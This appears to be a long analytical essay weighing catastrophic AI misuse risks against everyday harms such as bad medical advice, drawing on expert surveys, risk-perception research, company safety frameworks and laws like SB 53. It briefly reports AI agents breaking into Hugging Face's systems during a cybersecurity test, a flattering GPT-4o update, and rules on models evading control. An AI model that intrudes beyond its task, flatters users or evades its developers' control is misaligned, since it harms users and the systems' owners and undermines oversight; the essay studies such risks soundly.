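Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes are probably correlated, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the categories overlap. Even with complete overlap, the chance of some catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so anyone who accepts the experts' figures has to accept at least a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

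How believable that is depends on what the experts took catastrophe to mean. They had to say "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years, and the wording leaves unclear whether to consider one event or add up many small losses. One expert treated the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year and wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already far exceed it. On that reading, the answer for cyberattacks should be close to 100%, not 21%. Anterola and colleagues estimate damage of $67.9 billion a year, which would pass $100 billion in about 18 months.

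Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would also be a catastrophe on this scale, even in a future that was good for society overall. Under the additive reading, a 10% chance for many of the risks is easy to believe, because $20 billion a year is roughly 0.02% of the world economy, but it is very hard to believe that each of 18 risks has a 10% chance of killing more than a million people by 2030.

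News coverage emphasized the more frightening reading of the one-in-five figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented it as the odds that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The harm covered by the figure could be that deadly, but it could also be purely financial.

The survey also leaves unclear what baseline experts should use when rating harm. One expert asked whether to rate absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI. Two experts who agree about the future could therefore give different ratings if they answer that question differently. Vasco Grilo raised a similar issue in a comment on a forum post by Slattery (2026), *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change,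 Grilo suggested, AI may have become part of everything relevant to the risks without increasing them.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below 10%. They argue that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, since a forecast of about 2% for weapons and cyberattacks would count as agreement. Slattery, one of the study's authors, makes a more modest claim in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

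The modest claim is easier to defend than the comparison with other industries. Neil Thompson, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that people would treat risks at this level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That argument would be strong if the 10% referred to a million deaths, but it is much weaker if much of the 10% comes from financial losses spread across the world.

### Risk matrices and how they go wrong

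Organisations often rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and often a colour. People place each risk in a cell and deal with the highest-rated risks first. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains that many users believe these ratings reflect an underlying numerical ranking.

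Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that they need not. A simple grid might divide likelihood at 50% and severity at 500 deaths, and rate a risk low if it falls below both lines, medium if it is above only one, and high if it is above both.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| B | 10% | 650 | Medium | 65 |
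| C | 70% | 50 | Medium | 35 |

The matrix ranks Risk A last, although Risk A has more than twice the expected deaths of Risk B and four times those of Risk C. Adding rows and columns makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when likelier risks tend to be less severe. Misuse and everyday harm often fit that pattern, since a pandemic is rare and enormous while a bad medical answer is common and usually harmless.

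Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists Cox's objections but defends matrices as a way to start a discussion, keep a workshop on track and present complicated information. He warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Both positions are reasonable, because a matrix can help a team notice a risk it had forgotten but is a bad way to choose between two risks already on the list.

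The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the 24 Delphi risks by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm. It uses dots instead of coloured cells, which avoids the sudden jumps in a risk matrix. But the experts divided 100 points among severity levels once for each risk in each scenario, and both axes seem to be calculated from that division. A risk with many points on the upper levels will tend to be high on both axes, so the second axis adds less information than it appears to.

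Two widely used guides allow better methods. Saeri and colleagues report that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that organisations have to triage because resources are limited and some risks are more severe. Following the ISO advice requires an estimate of expected harm, which neither a coloured cell nor a score of 3.49 provides. The Delphi study also didn't ask how well particular measures would work, so it ranks risks by danger rather than by how much good an extra dollar would do.

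### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Forecasting surveys use narrower questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

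These answers are much easier to convert into deaths than a severity score. Each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, as in Righetti's model, there would be 30,000 more expected deaths a year. The reviewers of that model gave lower yearly chances, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, though they considered only lone attackers and counted epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

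Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 7%. Both are far below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. The Delphi category also covers cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and financial losses alone can qualify. The 21% is also a mean, which a few very high estimates can pull up, while the epidemic figures are medians.

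Older forecasts were lower still, partly because they concerned much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for a catastrophe that kills around 800 million people. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament both considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. The tournament took place before ChatGPT, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

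One advantage of narrow questions is that researchers can sometimes check the answers. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median virologist expected 40% of beginners with models to finish the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but the result gives reason to doubt that knowing a field well is enough to predict what will happen in it.

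Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

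The respondents then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without them, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in beginners' success would only about double the estimated risk, which seems reasonable because the total also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills.

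The estimates also moved closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to seeing other people's forecasts, but only the results were new evidence about biology. People may also have moved towards the group because they didn't want to be outliers, even without anyone watching. A Delphi study has the same weakness, so agreement among experts in its last round is a poor measure of their accuracy.

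None of these forecasting surveys asked about everyday harm. Researchers could ask the same people to estimate how many deaths AI-assisted attacks will cause in 2028 and how many net deaths chatbot health advice will cause that year, allowing negative answers in case the advice saves lives overall. The answers would be rough, but they would be in the same unit.

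## Correcting for vivid cases in public and policy attention

Experts and the public can both misjudge a risk because of its salience, which is how easily a case comes to mind, regardless of how frequent or large the harm is. People can easily picture a plague made with AI, although none has ever happened, and they easily remember the death of a named teenager, although one case isn't enough to estimate how often such deaths occur. Millions of slightly wrong answers are hard to picture. A fair comparison of misuse and everyday harm has to correct for salience in all three cases.

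### Why some risks come to mind more easily

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "make".

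In another experiment, 99 people listened to lists of names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, and 80 of the listeners wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous.

Ease of recall is usually a good guide to how common something is, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes a case memorable. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who tries to judge whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide by recalling past patients who did. Nearly all of those patients were depressed, but most depressed patients never attempt suicide. Someone who reads the chat histories of ten users who died by suicide could make the same mistake about chatbots.

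Tversky and Kahneman suggested, without testing it, that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. A detailed story about an AI-made plague might have the same effect. But they also cite research on flood plains, where people struggled to imagine a flood worse than those they had seen. People may therefore overestimate the risk of such a plague because they have read a gripping scenario, or underestimate it because nothing like it has happened, and the theory doesn't predict which error is larger.

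Deaths that happen one at a time tend to get too little attention. In a 1978 study that Read the Sequences' *Availability* summarises, people thought accidents killed about as many as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. Harm from a wrong medical answer is similarly easy to overlook because it usually happens in private and rarely makes the news.

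Feelings, as well as memory, affect how risky a hazard seems. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that people saw a hazard as riskier when it inspired dread, meaning that it seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood also worried them. In one survey of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

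An engineered pandemic has nearly all of these characteristics. A chatbot that discusses suicide with a child also inspires dread, and the technology is unfamiliar. A wrong answer about blood-pressure pills is much less frightening. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* similarly compares plane crashes with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people but not all at once.

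It can be reasonable to dread an event that would kill a million people at once, because society couldn't correct course afterward. But it is a mistake to let that dread raise the estimate of how likely the event is.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argued that strong emotions make people pay too little attention to probability. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes an experiment in which law students said what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Students who got only the question offered about $60 on average, while those who first read a gruesome description of cancer offered about $210.

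That result is weak evidence that people neglect probability, because students may have concluded from the description that cancer was worse than they had thought. A better test changes the probability and keeps the outcome the same. In one such experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as a 100% chance. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that people may value removing each of two dreadful risks almost equally even if one is 20 times as likely as the other.

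This could distort both sides of the comparison. A reader frightened by the idea of a plague may react the same way whether forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or 1%. A parent who reads about a teenager's death may react the same way whether the danger is one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

### How a case becomes a public issue

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large economic effects. They argued that these effects depend on how people and institutions respond to a hazard as well as on its physical danger. Retelling can also change the message. Jagiello and Hills describe an experiment in which information about a controversial topic drifted towards negative statements as people passed it along a chain.

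Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a larger version of this process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). When some people express alarm, others find the danger easier to think of and mention it too, which makes it seem more plausible still. Some people join in because they treat others' concern as evidence, and some keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade on purpose.

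A cascade of public concern can form around a real danger, so we shouldn't dismiss a risk just because many people are suddenly talking about it. But a thousand worried people who all rely on the same report provide little more evidence than one. This applies to warnings from AI executives about biological weapons as much as to news stories about chatbots and suicide.

A named victim may also attract more help than a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. However, a 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no such difference, so the effect may be small or depend on the setting.

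Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that such events have a much greater effect on what legislators discuss when organised groups are ready to use them.

### Two cases, from event to official action

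Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His death got little public attention until 26 August, when his parents sued OpenAI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows that Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply around then. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for years, rose too.

Federal officials responded within weeks. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September. On 13 October, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots.

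The attention followed the lawsuit rather than the death, so a similar death might have had no effect on policy if the family hadn't sued. Some official action had begun before the lawsuit. On 25 August, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. The California bill dated from January, a few months after news coverage of the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. Raine's case probably sped up a response that was already under way, which fits Birkland's findings.

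Concern about AI-assisted pandemics followed a similar path in 2023. In June, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT described a class exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, and journalists covered the exercise the same month. On 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks within two or three years. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to study the danger and develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

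Nobody had been hurt, and the exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show what the students would have found with a search engine. The controlled trials that RAND and OpenAI published in early 2024 found no clear effect. The order could still have been reasonable, because officials can justifiably act before they have firm evidence if waiting could be disastrous, and later models were much more capable. We also can't tell how much the exercise influenced the order, because biosecurity specialists had been asking for DNA screening for years.

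In both cases, officials acted before anyone had measured how often the harm occurs. Nobody could draw up a similar timeline for wrong medical answers, because they happen every day and no single date stands out.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings distract from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

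The best test of this claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

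In the final version of the survey, participants then judged whether AI could cause different outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they even made people more likely to think AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points.

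One result pointed towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points instead. The margin of error, calculated from the reported P value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so the June result is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's. But the two experiments weren't identical. In May, half of the participants were British and each person rated fewer statements.

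In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks than about possible catastrophes. More precisely, they thought present harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk similarly, which is surprising if the catastrophes would end humanity. A ten-point scale, like the Delphi study's five levels, probably can't capture differences that large.

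The study is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't settle how budgets or legislators' time are allocated, because someone can rate both dangers a nine, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of lobbying and news coverage. The study's categories differ from misuse and everyday harm too, since its present harms include deepfakes and its existential risks include AI escaping human control.

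There is less evidence about real decisions. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud and job losses as well as biological weapons. In August 2023, a few months after a wave of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $570,000 in its previous grant to the group. These examples count against a severe crowding-out effect, but we don't know what the government or the foundation would have done without the warnings.

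A better experiment would show legislators' staff different news stories, then have them divide a fixed number of hearing hours among AI risks. Researchers should also test the reverse effect, whether headlines about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe. They could use Hoes and Gilardi's data, which are public and include people who read only about present harms.

### What polls and message tests measure

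Pollsters can make two worries look equal or very unequal depending on how they ask. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that various polls also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. But when people ranked the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

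Those polls are more than a year old, so AI may rank higher now. The two kinds of question should still produce different results, because people can say they are concerned about something without giving anything up.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans to choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

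Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. People therefore don't treat every catastrophic danger alike, and the low score for existential risk is not evidence that they don't care about biological weapons.

The mental health messages also suggest that a vivid story isn't always compelling. One of the least popular messages was a personal story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as most and least compelling about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can make a whole subject look unpopular.

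Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to build public pressure for AI regulation. They argue that anger about suicides could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. That is plausible for general rules, but they acknowledge that a campaign could achieve little beyond age limits on chatbots. A message that gets people to sign a petition also isn't necessarily about the largest harm.

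### What gets into incident databases

Records of incidents depend heavily on the press, which limits how well counting them can keep people from being swayed by a single story. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group them by incident. In January 2025, the database had 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports. An event is therefore much less likely to appear if nobody noticed it or no journalist wrote about it.

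The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also relies on news coverage. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation*, covers press reports about studies in The Lancet Digital Health and Nature Medicine. An AI-generated explanation classifies this as an incident in which harm has occurred, and the entry lists the harm as physical injury. But a study that finds dangerous answers doesn't establish that anyone was injured. (The OECD says that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.)

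The entry could also understate everyday harm, because it counts a problem that may affect millions of people as one incident, the same as a single deepfake scam.

Rao and colleagues compared the incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write about. They collected about 460,000 model cards, which describe AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, for the developers' view and used the MIT repository for the researchers'. The table gives the share of each source that falls into five of the repository's seven categories.

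| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. They are probably right that developers overlook fraud. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents, while all malicious use makes up only 4% of the risks that developers mention.

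The case against researchers is weaker. A list of possible risks isn't a forecast of how often each will happen, and researchers may write about a danger because it hasn't happened yet. Rao and colleagues make this point about socioeconomic harms, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace, but it also applies to biological weapons.

The table also doesn't show that malicious use does 11 times as much damage as overreliance. A scam has a victim, a criminal and often a police report, so it is easy to write about. Someone who followed bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the database may reflect biases in media coverage.

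The developers' column counts repeated mentions, and about 96% of the risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of others. A popular template can therefore count thousands of times, even if the people who copied it never thought about the risks.

### A check for striking cases

Four questions help readers work out what they can infer about the size of a risk from a striking case. The table applies the questions to the two cases traced above and to a wrong medical answer.

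| Question | Raine's death | The class exercise on pandemics | A wrong medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many users are there? | ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but the number of teenagers matters more | The relevant users are people who want to cause a pandemic, probably very few | More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day |
| How many such cases are there? | Several lawsuits, but no full count | No publicly documented attack | About one in five donated health conversations was high-risk, but nobody has counted the injuries |
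| What would have happened anyway? | Some teenagers would have died without a chatbot, and chatbots may have helped others to survive | The students might have found the same facts with a search engine | The person might have asked a doctor, a web forum or nobody |
| Who chose to report it? | His parents and their lawyers | Researchers who wanted stricter DNA screening | Usually nobody, unless researchers collect conversations |

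The last question matters because different harms have very different chances of becoming news. A rough correction is to divide the number of reports by the share of cases that get reported:

estimated cases = reported cases ÷ share of cases reported

Suppose, using invented rates, that newspapers report 10% of suicides and 0.1% of injuries from bad medical advice. If they have covered 20 of each, there were about 200 suicides and 20,000 injuries. A reader who compared only the number of stories would think the two were equally common.

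Dividing the number of reported cases by the reporting rate doesn't work for something that has never happened, because the result is always zero. For an AI-made plague, the estimate has to consider the steps that lead to one, such as how many people try and how many could do the laboratory work. Dismissing the plague because there are no cases is as serious an error as treating a frightening scenario as a forecast.

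If nobody can answer the first three questions, the case is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to move money from addressing one kind of harm to addressing another.

A case shouldn't be ignored because of who reported it, since people with an interest in it may still be right. It is more useful to ask what they were likely to leave out, such as users who got good advice or students who made no progress.

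The check also can't reveal harms that nobody has reported. To find those, researchers would need random samples of ordinary conversations and a way to follow up with the users.

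## How laws and company rules divide the two kinds of harm

Companies and lawmakers have already set priorities between misuse and everyday harm in their rules. Leading AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and promise stronger safeguards once those abilities reach certain levels. California, New York and the European Union have written much of that approach into law. Wrong advice and emotional reliance mostly come under other rules, which courts and regulators enforce after people get hurt. Nearly all the rules designed for severe harm would exclude a harm that killed 10,000 people a year, one at a time.

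### What the largest developers treat as severe

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company or law requires extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose policies use such thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

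| | Size of harm | Main dangers covered | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones need them during development too |
| Anthropic | No number, but COVID-19 is the yardstick for new weapons | Known and new biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Anthropic keeps up or strengthens its protections and publishes reports on the remaining risk |
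| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no number | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Google DeepMind applies the mitigation approach it has set out for that level |

OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to stop once it starts. The last two criteria exclude most everyday harms, however large. For example, people could already get bad medical advice online in 2021, and a company can correct a chatbot after the first deaths.

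Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats as an example. Its threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which the World Health Organization links to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

OpenAI also used to track persuasion, the category closest to emotional reliance. It dropped persuasion in 2025, arguing that the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and often needs solutions from society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that OpenAI should still do its part even if society needs to act too. That seems right, though a persuasion category would mostly have covered propaganda and manipulation, and wrong medical answers would still have been outside the framework.

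Companies can also loosen rules they set for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

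OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version of the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

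### A threshold in use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

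OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI trained it to refuse more often. In a test of attempts to get round the safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that the new checks against misuse would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work.

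Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its response was closer to a slowdown, because smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Still, the threshold changed the company's behaviour before any customer had the model.

OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called a rewrite. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and they respond to misbehaving agents and stronger cyber abilities. None would bring health advice into the framework.

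### Where companies handle wrong advice and emotional reliance

The same companies deal with everyday harm through usage policies, which limit what customers may do, and through documents that describe how a model should behave. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic handles concerns other than catastrophe through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind leaves risks below "severe" to Google's other safety practices.

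OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its models for tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This puts much of the responsibility on customers, and ChatGPT still answers medical questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, covers the answers they give, including how to respond to someone at risk of suicide.

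OpenAI tests for everyday harm before releasing new models. HealthBench, which it published in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria from 262 physicians. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

A bad result on these tests has less certain consequences than a Critical rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The automated tests had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI then said that problems such as hallucination and unreliability could block a launch. That was an improvement, but it leaves more to judgement at each launch than the weapons rules, which set fixed thresholds and duties.

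### Laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by both size and cause. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
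- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, because the law doesn't set a test that a model has to pass, but they can now be penalized for breaking their own published rules.

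New York's RAISE Act is similar. The legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments changed it to California's figure of more than 50. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. These laws resemble the company policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

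The EU's definition is broader and sets no minimum number of deaths. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale. Developers can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the act's rules for these models.

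OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules. It covers the Code's four risks, and OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI paraphrases the Californian threshold as more than 50 fatalities, leaving out the serious injuries that also count under the statute. The company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, so the severe risk closest to everyday conversation gets the least testing beforehand.

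*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed going further, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Such a law would strengthen the controls on catastrophic risk much more than those on bad advice.

### Laws on everyday harm

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in crisis to help. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law is partly preventive, because some of these duties apply before the chatbot talks to anyone, but it sets no limit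 on how often a chatbot may fail. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

The states suing OpenAI rely on older consumer protection laws, which apply to chatbots as they do to other products. Families can sue for negligence or over a defective product. These laws cover far more kinds of harm than SB 53, but somebody has to notice the harm and bring a case.

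Medical-device law is the main exception to the pattern, because it can require review before a product goes on sale. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. An app sold to diagnose heart attacks could need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside those rules. Two products that give the same wrong answer about chest pain can therefore be regulated differently, partly because of how their companies describe them.

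Britain's 2023 Online Safety Act covers a chatbot mainly if it searches the web, lets users share content with one another or produces pornography. In February 2026, the government said it would bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging someone to kill themselves is a crime in Britain, so the change could matter a great deal in suicide cases. Wrongly telling someone in good faith that two drugs are safe together is usually not a crime, even if the person dies as a result.

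### Ten thousand deaths a year

Suppose that 10,000 ordinary users die each year because they follow wrong health advice from a general-purpose chatbot. This invented figure works out to about 27 deaths a day, spread around the world, and nobody intended any of them.

| Rule | Would it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
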